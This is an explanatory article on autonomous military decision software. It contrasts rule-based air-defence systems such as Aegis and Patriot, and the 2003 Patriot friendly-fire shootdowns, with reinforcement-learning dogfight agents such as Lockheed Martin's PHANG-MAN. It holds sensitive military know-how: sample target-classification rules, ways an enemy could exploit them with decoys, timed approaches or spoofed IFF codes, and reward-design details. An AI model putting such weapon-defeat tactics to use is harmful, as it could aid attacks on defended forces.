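# Reinforcement learning in war: from scripted rules to strategies learned in simulated battles

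## Written rules and learned policies: what is being compared

For decades, military software that chooses its own actions has followed rules that people wrote. A newer kind learns its tactics through reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program fights many simulated engagements and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely. Most public evidence on the newer kind comes from air combat, where researchers have moved from simulations to test flights in fighter aircraft.

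The difference between written rules and learned policies shows when an opponent closes in from behind in a dogfight. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built a set of practice opponents for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran in 2019 and 2020. One of them contained a small state machine, as DeMay, White and colleagues explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). When it detected an aircraft coming up behind, it could select a strategy labelled "flare" and slow down sharply so that the pursuer would overshoot. Someone had anticipated that situation and written the response in advance.

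Lockheed Martin's entry in the same contest had no such line. Fifty times per simulated second, it took in the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and output values for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*). No engineer wrote those values. The program might well brake in the same position, but it would do so because braking from similar positions had tended to earn reward in training.

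### Basic terms

Both programs are agents, meaning software that observes a situation and acts in it. The state is the situation at one moment. In the dogfight, it consists of each aircraft's position, speed, orientation and damage. Real sensors detect only part of the state, with errors, whereas the AlphaDogfight simulator supplied exact values for both sides. An action is anything the agent can do next, from a throttle setting to a command such as "attack that unit". A policy maps states to actions. Researchers often write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For example, in one state a policy might give a hard left turn a probability of 0.8 and level flight 0.2.

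In a scripted agent, people wrote that mapping. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) uses the term for all methods that don't use machine learning, including state machines and behaviour trees. A state machine has a fixed set of modes and written conditions for switching between them. For example, an opponent closing from behind switches the agent to "flare" mode. A behaviour tree works through a branching series of checks at every step. The paper's scripted agent for Atlatl, a simple ground wargame on a map of hexagons, first compares the strength of the two sides and sets its posture to offensive or defensive. Each unit then checks whether an enemy is in range. If so, it attacks, choosing a target at random if there are several. If not, it scores the hexagons it can reach and moves to the one with the lowest score. Because of the random choice, a scripted agent can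 act differently in the same situation.

Reward is the number used in training to measure how well the agent is doing. Papasimeon and Benke (2021), in *Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research*, give an example from their work at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, where one simulated aircraft has to get behind another. One of their reward formulas gives 1 point when the pursuer is within 60 degrees of the target's tail, has the target within 30 degrees of its own direction of flight, is between its weapon's minimum and maximum range, and roughly matches the target's speed. Otherwise it gives 0. The formula specifies where the pursuer should end up, but not how to get there.

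Reinforcement learning develops a policy by trial and error. The agent tries actions, mostly poor ones at first, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely in similar states. The learned policy is usually a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers to compute actions from observations.

The agent also needs opponents, which in self-play are current or earlier copies of itself. DeMay and colleagues' laboratory kept a store of frozen past versions and set the newest agent against them, drawing the stronger ones more often. Once the newest agent won often enough, the software added a copy of it to the store and continued training against the larger set. Outside the military, the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained for an online strategy game without any human games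 to imitate. It held first place on the game's public one-against-one ladder over a two-month deployment.

### Autonomy, learning in battle and other kinds of AI

A weapon can be autonomous without having learned its behaviour, though public debate tends to treat "autonomous" and "learned" as the same property. The US Department of Defense, in a directive whose wording DefenseScoop (2023) reproduces, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition concerns what people do after activation, not how the software reaches its choice, so the American air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot can meet it in full in their automatic modes while following only written rules. The definition has hardly changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version dropped the word "human"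 before "operator" and kept the rest. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out that autonomous weapons have existed for decades and that the early ones, such as missiles that home on radar transmitters, were comparatively simple.

The reverse case also exists. In flight tests that DARPA (2026) reported in July, an agent flew a modified F-16 while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it and could return to manual control by flipping a switch. How an agent acquired its tactics and how much freedom it has are separate facts, and a commander needs to know both. Discussing them is harder because, according to Just Security, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning while an update of the directive is pending, and people routinely confuse the narrower terms too.

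A learned policy normally stops learning before it is used in combat, although the word "learned" can suggest otherwise. Developers train the policy in a simulator, fix the numbers in the network and then load the result onto the aircraft. The Swedish manufacturer Saab trained its agent in simulation before flying it, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Company advertising can obscure this sequence. Wood and colleagues report that the German firm Helsing advertises that its air combat agent Centaur can acquire decades of virtual experience in 24 hours, but the agent gains that experience in the simulator. Freezing the policy is practical because one that kept changing in service would soon differ from the one that testers had examined.

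A frozen policy can still seem to adapt, because its input changes. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes one network that takes in 30 variables from the present moment and the same 30 from each of the five previous time steps. Such a network may respond differently to an opponent who has just turned hard than to one who has flown straight, even though the numbers inside it stay the same. The policy itself changes only when someone trains it again and issues a new version.

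A policy trained on simulated battles also differs from the systems people usually associate with "military AI". An image recogniser takes a picture and outputs a label or a location. The South Korean anti-tank missile Cheongeom carries one trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. A language model continues text, and the US military uses an application built on one to search its own regulations. The learned policy outputs an action and is trained on simulated engagements, as in GhostPlay, a German project that studies air defence against drone swarms.

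Wood and colleagues, who discuss all three systems, argue that a criticism of one kind often does not apply to another. They ask whether the missile's 800,000 training frames, less than ten hours of film, are enough for it to recognise a vehicle reliably. Their worry about reinforcement learning is that an agent that has played millions of games may arrive at strategies that no person would have considered and nobody can explain. More training images would not solve that problem. Still, one weapon may contain every kind of system. A drone could receive its task through a language model, find a vehicle with an image recogniser and manoeuvre with a learned policy. After an accident, investigators would have to work out which component had failed.

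### The scale between rules and networks

The drawbacks of written rules led researchers to look for alternatives well before anyone flew a learned policy. Gorton and colleagues of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment describe the usual procedure, in which developers question expert pilots, turn the answers into a conceptual model and then turn the model into code. This process is laborious and can lose knowledge at each step. The resulting simulated opponents are so predictable that instructors have to control many aspects of their behaviour by hand to give trainee pilots useful practice. Papasimeon and Benke add that hand-written behaviour records how people operate existing equipment, so it may be a poor guide to uncrewed aircraft, which forces will probably use differently.

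Most of the alternatives fall between a written rulebook and a neural network. In a fully written system, people supply both the rules and the numbers in them. For example, one of the simpler AlphaDogfight practice opponents flew at maximum speed directly towards its target if the target was more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off. Programmers had tuned such commands by hand until they worked acceptably.

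In the next approach, people write the rules and a search procedure adjusts them. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate agents, scores each in simulation, combines the better ones and makes small random changes to the offspring. Researchers have applied it to behaviour trees and to fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. Gorton and colleagues give the rule "if the enemy is in pursuit and close, jink", where "jink" means to make an abrupt evasive turn. If the situation counts as "in pursuit" to degree 0.9 and as "close" to degree 0.4, the whole rule holds to the lower degree, 0.4, and the aircraft jinks if that exceeds a set threshold. Evolutionary search can produce strong opponents. Pope and colleagues mention an agent built from evolved fuzzy rules that beat a graduate of the US Air Force weapons school in simulation.

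Dynamic scripting, a method that began in video games, applies reinforcement learning to written rules. People fill a rulebase with if-then rules, each of which has a weight. Before an engagement, the software draws a few rules to make a script, and a rule with 30 per cent of the total weight has a 30 per cent chance of being picked at a given draw. Rewards then raise the weights of some rules, and the weights of the others fall so that the total stays constant. People can still read each rule, but they do not choose which rules are combined in a script.

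Hybrid systems use written rules for some decisions and learned policies for others. Black and Darken put a learned "manager" in charge of three scripted units. The manager picks one of 49 areas of the map as the units' objective, and they travel there and fight by written rules. It chooses again only when the surviving units have arrived. Other designers use written rules for the higher-level decisions and learned policies for the lower-level ones.

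Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent is further towards the neural-network end of the range, though people shaped it more than its stream of control values suggests. Its engineers trained three policies, each with its own reward function and a network of 12,288 artificial neurons in a single hidden layer, and then trained a fourth policy to switch among them. An end-to-end system instead uses one network to turn observations into controls. The eight AlphaDogfight teams covered much of this range, from expert systems through hybrids to pure machine learning. Of the 24 groups of studies that Gorton and colleagues surveyed, three-quarters used neural networks.

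Systems along this scale differ in whether a person can read the rule that produced an action and whether a person chose that rule. People can read evolved fuzzy rules even though no one selected their final form. Someone who has to approve a weapon is therefore in a different position with evolved rules than with a rulebook that colleagues wrote or a network that nobody can read. An outsider can learn little about which position applies from the label "AI-enabled" or "rule-based".

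### From early research to test flights

Pope and colleagues trace research on air combat algorithms back to the 1950s. Much of it tried to put expert knowledge into rules for countering an opponent's manoeuvres or treated the fight as an optimisation problem. Interest in learning grew after reinforcement learning reached expert or superhuman level at Go in 2016 and at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 in 2019. The AlphaDogfight Trials applied reinforcement learning to simulated dogfights, and by 2023 learned agents were flying a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in close-range combat manoeuvres against a crewed F-16 (the date is from El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the developer's own account, reports that in April 2026 the X-62A flew 27 intercepts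 of a live target under AI control, using data from its own infrared sensor. The F-16 flights that DARPA announced in July 2026, with testing under way by June, used a standard fleet aircraft, and Saab's trials on the Gripen E extended the work to distances at which pilots cannot see each other. All of these were tests, and when Pope and colleagues wrote, the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service still ran on deterministic rules.

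If learned tactics reach service, forces will need to know how well they can predict an agent's behavior before they use it. A reviewer can read written rules, although a long rulebook may contain combinations that its authors never considered. To assess a neural network, the reviewer has to rely mainly on tests, and an enemy will look for situations that the tests left out. Command is also a concern, because the officer who sends the agent out is responsible for tactics that neither the officer nor the programmer chose, and may have only seconds to stop them. Another concern is escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. An agent rewarded for winning dogfights gets no credit for leaving an opponent room to turn away, which may be what its own government wants most in a crisis.

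## How rule-following weapons decide, and how they fail

A common argument for written rules is that they make a weapon's behaviour predictable, and the record of rule-following weapons in war can be used to test it. Much of that record concerns three American air-defence systems. Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, Patriot is the Army's missile system for defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, and Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. Phalanx, like the other two, can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026). The systems differ in who defines those conditions and how easily anyone can change them.

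### From radar track to shot

An air-defence system starts from a track, a series of radar detections that the software attributes to one moving object, with estimates of its speed, altitude and heading. On an Aegis ship, the software merges data from several sensors into a single track file, according to NAVSEA, the U.S. Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems. Operators then select a weapon, and the software calculates when to fire and where the missile should meet the target. The main radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A crew could not assess nearly that many one by one during an attack.

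The system also needs evidence of identity, which it gets mainly from identification friend or foe (IFF). The defender sends a radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. If the transponder is broken, the aircraft doesn't answer, and IFF can't distinguish it from an enemy missile.

Rules then sort the tracks into classes and determine what happens to each. The simplified rules below, with invented thresholds, are for a battery defending itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

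```
Classification rule
IF    speed is above 200 metres per second
AND   altitude is below 10,000 metres
AND   heading is within 10 degrees of the line to the battery
AND   the track is descending
AND   there is no valid IFF reply
THEN  class = anti-radiation missile

Engagement rule
IF    class = anti-radiation missile
AND   predicted impact is within 5 kilometres of the battery
THEN  automatic mode: fire
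      manual mode: alert the operator and wait
```

Suppose a track is descending through an altitude of 5,500 metres at 230 metres per second. Its heading is 4 degrees off the line to the battery, and it has sent no IFF reply. It passes all five tests, so the software classifies it as an anti-radiation missile. It loses that classification if a valid reply arrives or if it turns 15 degrees away. If the programmer had set the minimum speed at 600 metres per second, the track would never have qualified. The tests establish only that the object has five properties typical of such missiles, and a fighter returning to land can have them too.

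### Who sets the rules

The rules in Aegis are called doctrine statements, and each ship's crew writes its own. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes the process, drawing on interviews with a former destroyer captain and a demonstration at a training centre. Months before a deployment, the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis consider the mission and likely threats, then recommend a set of statements, which the captain approves. A ship in the western Pacific may therefore have different rules from one in the Persian Gulf. The Navy specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* also describes doctrine as something people insert manually to adjust and select the combat system's automated reactions.

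Aegis has four settings for engagements. In Manual, sailors carry out each engagement themselves. Semi-Auto automates part of the firing calculation but leaves the decision to a person. Auto SM automates more of the process, but someone must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In Auto-Special, the system fires at any track that meets its parameters unless someone intervenes. The first three settings keep a human in the loop, because a person must approve each engagement, while Auto-Special puts the human on the loop, as a supervisor who can stop it. A captain can combine the settings, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave less time to decide.

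Crews also test their doctrine after they arrive in the area, to check whether anything in the local environment would cause the system to fire in peacetime. During these tests, the Fire Inhibit Switch is off, which cuts the voltage to the weapons. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorized in writing, may activate doctrine. In the demonstration Scharre watched, a manual engagement took under a minute and an Auto-Special one only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key and switched the weapons off again as soon as the missile had launched.

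These precautions take time. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis system needs an operator's permission to fire, as is standard in peacetime. By the time the crew has sounded the alarm, the missiles are less than five seconds away, and they hit the ship. The scenario shows why navies keep an automatic setting that they rarely want to use.

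Phalanx can work alone or as part of a larger system. In a June 1993 test aboard USS Whidbey Island, engineers combined data from the gun's radars with data from the ship's other sensors (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001). They then linked the combined picture to the gun and a short-range missile, with doctrine controlling both.

Patriot crews had much less influence over their rules in 2003. According to Scharre, they could choose among a handful of operating modes, but designers had written the rules within each mode years earlier. The software classified a track by properties such as speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to an article about the Tornado case (described below) on The Cove, an Australian Army website.

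### Scripted opponents in simulators

Combat simulators use similar rules to choose manoeuvres. For the AlphaDogfight Trials, DeMay and colleagues built four tiers of opponents. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile, without reacting to anything. The laboratory used agents at that level to check that commands reached the simulated aircraft at the right rate. "Rosie" made small changes in altitude and speed at set times. "BUD FSM", the state machine with the "flare" response, recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted reply. It represented a novice pilot. The top tier, "AlphaMav0", was a learned agent that represented an expert.

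BUD FSM's state machine selected a strategy, which set a desired heading, altitude and speed. An ordinary flight controller then turned those values into stick and throttle movements. If the aircraft braked at a bad moment, a programmer could trace the braking to the strategy that produced it and the condition that triggered that strategy.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. Most of the public detail comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

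The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The crew interrogated the track and got no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. Their rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom they may use force, allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

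The Board found that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's equipment for encrypted IFF worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown that the track was friendly.

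The Board thought the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The other contributory factors it listed were the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the missing codes, the battery's isolation, the IFF fault and the planning of aircraft routes. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft's transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

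In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) writes that the crew had less than 10 seconds. The Board's figure of about a minute is probably more reliable, since its members had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Even a minute leaves little time to consult a headquarters by relay.

The other shootdown took place on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it. Each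 group's report made the other groups more confident. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and White died. Central Command decided against disciplinary action and did not explain in its public summary how three groups of operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggests that interference between radars may have been the cause. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminate one aircraft, one may receive an echo of the other's pulse, calculate the wrong distance and display an object that doesn't exist. A series of such errors could look like a ballistic missile. Postol presents this as a guess, and the published findings don't confirm it. But Patriot had fired at false targets before.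 The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes launches near Dhahran in January 1991 that most reports did not identify as reactions to false targets until after the war.

### Were the weapons predictable?

The argument that written rules make a weapon predictable depends on three premises: people can read the rules, they know what inputs the rules will receive, and the rules do not interact in unforeseen ways.

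Patriot's designers could read its rules, but this did not make the weapon predictable for its crews, who had not written the rules and, in Scharre's account, did not necessarily understand the intent behind them. Hawley found that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and warnings about it did not reach operator training. The Army instead taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and they still believed that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

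The premise about inputs failed most clearly. The rule for anti-radiation missiles treated a missing IFF reply as evidence of hostility, which makes sense only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply, and in 2003 they did not. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The software processed its input as intended, but the Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder was silent, and the Patriot crew had no way to tell an aircraft with a faulty transponder from a missile.

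A rule that works well when most tracks are hostile can be dangerous when nearly all of them are friendly, because even rare errors can then make up a large share of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, which would be an excellent record in most tests, but they were 18 per cent of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts by American Patriot units.

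The rules also interacted with one another and with written procedures outside the software. Broad classification criteria were defensible if somebody would check the result, as was permission to fire in self-defence if the classification was reliable. The published approach to the Tornado's base was a reasonable route for aircraft, but its planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Each set of rules relied on another part of the system to prevent a mistake. The procedure for sharing reports had a similar weakness in the F/A-18 case. Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence if they are likely to make different mistakes, but these two used the same type of system and observed the same aircraft.

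Written rules still let people predict how a weapon will respond to a given input. Anyone who had tested Patriot's criteria before the war on a descending Tornado that gave no IFF reply would have seen it misclassified. But to predict what a weapon will do in the field, someone also has to think of the right inputs to test, including those that arise when equipment breaks.

### What written rules offer

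Patriot's rules also did much of what the Army wanted. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A battery whose crew assessed every track at length before firing might have done worse.

Another advantage is that investigators can often find the fault. The British Board could explain why the classification criteria were too broad and recommend replacements. The Register (2004) recalls an earlier case, in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 Americans at Dhahran. A 1992 report by the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to a software problem in the weapons control computer. In both cases, people died before anyone corrected the fault,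 but engineers then knew which part of the software to change.

A weapon system can keep failing after a faulty rule is found. In December 2004, the U.S. Army announced changes to Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. Hawley's team later took part in an operational test of new software that addressed many of the problems of 2003. Friendly-fire incidents, dropped tracks and lost network connections were still far too frequent in the test, and many of the earlier problems with crew performance and training had returned. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gives part of the background. Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

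Rules can also let a commander decide in advance what a weapon should do, as Aegis captains do when they approve doctrine. Scharre argues that deciding in advance could have prevented the Navy's worst error with the system. In 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a commercial route and transmitting an identification signal, so a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired on it. The argument is plausible but untestable, and it assumes that the signal would have reached the software correctly.

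When Scharre wrote, Aegis ships had gone almost 30 years without a similar accident. Then, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely, according to Janes. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* reports that investigators blamed misidentification under pressure, along with degraded communications and identification equipment. By one account of the investigation, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. More than 20 years after the Patriot cases, unreliable identification had again contributed to an attack on a friendly aircraft, this time from a ship whose captain could set the rules.

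### When the enemy learns the rules

Hawley uses "brittleness" for the tendency of automated systems to break down in situations their designers did not expect. Such situations arose by accident in 2003, but an enemy who learns a system's rules can create them on purpose.

In the worked example above, a missile could approach 11 degrees off the direct line to the battery and turn in at the last moment, meeting the heading test too late for the crew to respond. The enemy could also send cheap decoys that pass every test, so that the battery uses up its missiles on them. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria by accident, and a drone built to meet them presumably could too. The enemy could also exploit identification codes, especially unencrypted ones such as Mode 1, because anyone who learned the current code could transmit it.

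Changing the thresholds does not remove this weakness, because criteria broad enough to catch more unfamiliar missiles would also put more friendly aircraft at risk. The tighter criteria that the British Board wanted would have been safer for friendly aircraft, but they could have missed a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret.

Scripted opponents in simulators have the same problem. A pilot who knows about BUD FSM's "flare" response can keep some distance, wait for it to slow down and then attack. The scripted agent in Atlatl always attacks an enemy in range rather than moving, so a player could hold it in place with one unit while others occupy a city, which earns points in every phase of the game. Black and Darken argue that such rigidity makes outcomes predictable and scripted agents less useful for wargames and planning.

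The owner of the rules can respond by keeping them secret, adding random choices or rewriting them. How well rewriting works depends on who is allowed to do it and how long it takes. An Aegis crew can prepare several sets of doctrine before a deployment and switch between them in seconds. Patriot crews in 2003 had to wait for new software, and the unit that would test it was still training in the summer of 2006.

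## How a policy learns to fight in simulation

Patriot crews had to wait for programmers to rewrite their weapon's rules, whereas the developers of a learned policy change its tactics by altering the reward, the opponents or the simulator and then training again. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent PHANG-MAN, which came second in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, is a good example of this process because Pope and colleagues published its reward formulas, training settings and internal test scores.

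### The simulated aircraft and its controls

PHANG-MAN flew in JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. The F-16 model has six degrees of freedom, so it can move along three axes and rotate about each. Many earlier researchers had used simpler physics or let their agents pick from ready-made manoeuvres such as "climb" and "turn". PHANG-MAN operated the flight controls directly, so it had to learn the manoeuvres as well as the tactics.

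The agent received the altitude, speed and orientation of both aircraft, and the distance and direction to the opponent. It also received its own rotation and acceleration, the positions of its control surfaces, and the thrust of its engine. For many of these values, it was also given the change over the previous ten steps, a fifth of a second. The engineers left out the damage to each aircraft, although the simulator supplied it.

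Each of the agent's three lower-level policies specialises in one way of fighting. The "control zone" policy tries to reach the area behind an opponent where the opponent cannot shake it off. The "aggressive shooter" and the "conservative shooter" concentrate on hitting the opponent and avoiding hits. The active policy sets the controls 50 times a second. A fourth, upper-level policy, the selector, chooses among the three ten times a second. A fight lasts at most 300 seconds, which allows 15,000 control settings and 3,000 choices of policy.

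### What the training algorithm maximises

Lockheed Martin's engineers trained all four networks with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest value of this sum:

```
π* = arg max  Σ  E [ r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)) ]
         π    t
```

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is a policy, and π* is the policy that makes the sum as large as possible.
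- Σ adds up the values for every time step t.
- E is the expected value, an average over the states and actions that occur when the agent flies by policy π.
- r_t is the reward at step t.
- s_t is the state at step t, and π(·|s_t) is the whole set of probabilities that the policy gives to the possible actions in that state.
- H is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread.
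- α, the "temperature", sets how much entropy counts compared with reward.

Suppose that in one state a policy gives a hard left turn a probability of 0.8 and level flight 0.2. Its entropy there is about 0.50. An even split would raise it to 0.69, and certainty would lower it to 0. If the two actions earn the same reward, the even split scores highest under the formula, so the agent keeps trying both. If one earns much more, the reward outweighs the entropy and the policy settles on that action.

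The algorithm also discounts later rewards, multiplying them by 0.99 for each step of delay. The lower-level policies take 50 steps a second, so a reward one second away counts for 61 per cent of its value, and one five seconds away for only 8 per cent. The selector takes ten steps a second, so a reward five seconds away still counts for 61 per cent. This gives the selector a stronger incentive than the lower-level policies to accept a short-term loss for a better position later.

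During training, up to 21 copies of the simulator ran in parallel on one large cloud computer, each with a recent copy of the policy. Every step produced a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The software kept five million of these records, equal to about 28 hours of flight at 50 steps a second, and repeatedly drew batches of 256 from them to train the policy.

For each record, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow the action. Say its estimate is 2.0. The aircraft earns 0.1 in the next step and reaches a state that the critic values at 2.5. The new target is 0.1 + 0.99 × 2.5, or 2.575. The original estimate was below this target, so the algorithm raises it slightly. The algorithm also adjusts the policy, called the actor, to make actions with high estimates more likely while keeping some entropy. PHANG-MAN's version could add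 up the rewards from as many as 25 steps before adding the critic's estimate of later rewards. A lower-level policy took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the selector took up to a week.

### Why the contest's score taught little at first

The simulated aircraft fired no bullets. An agent damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a 2-degree cone in front of its own nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. If d is the distance in feet, the damage per second was:

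```
D = (3000 − d) / 2500     if d is between 500 and 3,000
D = 0                     otherwise
```

The formula gives 1.0 at 500 feet (2,500/2,500), 0.5 at 1,750 feet, and 0 at 3,000 feet. If full health is 1, an opponent would last one second at 500 feet and two seconds at 1,750. An agent that came closer than 500 feet did no damage. An aircraft also lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, a limit that pilots call the hard deck.

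Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the contest, puts the cone at 1 degree. That figure is probably measured from the cone's centre line and the other across its full width, since PHANG-MAN's reward for a hit begins when the opponent is within 1 degree of the nose.

Such a cone covers about one in 13,000 of the directions an aircraft could point. An untrained policy moves the controls more or less at random and is far more likely to hit the ground than to hold an opponent in the cone. If nearly every flight earns zero, which researchers call a sparse reward, the algorithm cannot distinguish a bad turn from a slightly better one.

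The early agents flew badly. In Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet*, the DARPA manager Dan Javorsek recalls that many agents in the first trial, in late 2019, flew into the ground. Heron Systems, the small company that went on to win, told Aviation Week that in earlier trials its agents had broken the hard deck almost half the time when on the defensive.

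### How the reward produced a fighting style

Lockheed Martin used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards based on expert knowledge. These rewards depended mainly on two angles. The track angle is 0 degrees when the agent's nose points straight at the opponent and 180 when it points directly away. The adverse angle is 0 degrees when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 when it is directly in front.

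The control-zone policy's reward for position combined both angles. When the agent was well in front of the opponent, it got about −1, whichever way it was pointing. When it was well behind, it got 1 − (track angle/180). The two shooters instead had a term that used only the track angle, −(track angle/180)^(4/9). The difference is easiest to see in four extreme positions.

| Position of the agent | Track angle | Adverse angle | Control zone: reward for position | Shooters: reward for pointing |
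|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | 0° | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose with the opponent | 0° | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| Behind the opponent, flying away | 180° | 0° | 0 | −1 |
| In front, with the opponent chasing | 180° | 180° | −1 | −1 |

The position formula scores a head-on approach as low as being chased, while the pointing formula gives it the highest possible score. Because of the reward values the engineers chose, the control-zone policy learned to get behind its opponent, while the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

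Because of the power of 4/9, turning from 20 degrees off target to directly on target improves the shooters' score by 0.38, whereas turning from 180 degrees to 160 improves it by only 0.05. Most of the gain therefore comes near the end of the turn, where an agent has to be accurate to do damage.

Other terms added reward for hitting the opponent and subtracted it for taking hits. A penalty for flying low became noticeable at around 1,300 feet and reached 4 points at the hard deck, which encouraged the agent to keep a margin above it. The control-zone policy also earned reward for closing in from behind and lost some for getting so close that it might overshoot.

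The two shooters differed mainly in how their rewards treated distance. For the aggressive shooter, the multiplier on a hit fell from 4 at 1,000 feet to 2 at 2,900 feet. The conservative shooter's multiplier was 3 at any distance. As a result, the aggressive policy went for the most damaging shots even if they left it open to a counter-attack, and the conservative one tried to stay in a firing position even when each hit did little damage. Fighter pilots had advised on the control-zone formula. Experts, including a former pilot, watched recordings of the policies while the engineers adjusted the rewards.

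The engineers also chose where each fight began. They started the shooters' fights with one aircraft already in the other's cone, so that the stored records would contain plenty of shooting. These fights ended too quickly, sometimes after a single step, so the engineers gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. They later suspected that this change had made the agent too patient in the final.

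DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often rewards behaviour the developer did not intend, and that it can keep an agent from finding the best policy because the developer has specified part of the solution in advance. PHANG-MAN's position formula illustrates the second problem, because it penalised the head-on attacks that Heron's agent used to win the tournament. Lockheed Martin's agent could use these attacks freely only because it also contained policies with a different reward.

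### Training the selector

Once the three policies were good enough, the engineers froze them and trained the selector. Its reward was closer to the contest's own score than the policies' rewards had been. Hits given and taken carried a weight of 5, with a smaller penalty for pointing away from the opponent and the same penalty for flying low. Each policy had already learned to avoid the ground, but switching between them at the wrong moments could still take the aircraft too low.

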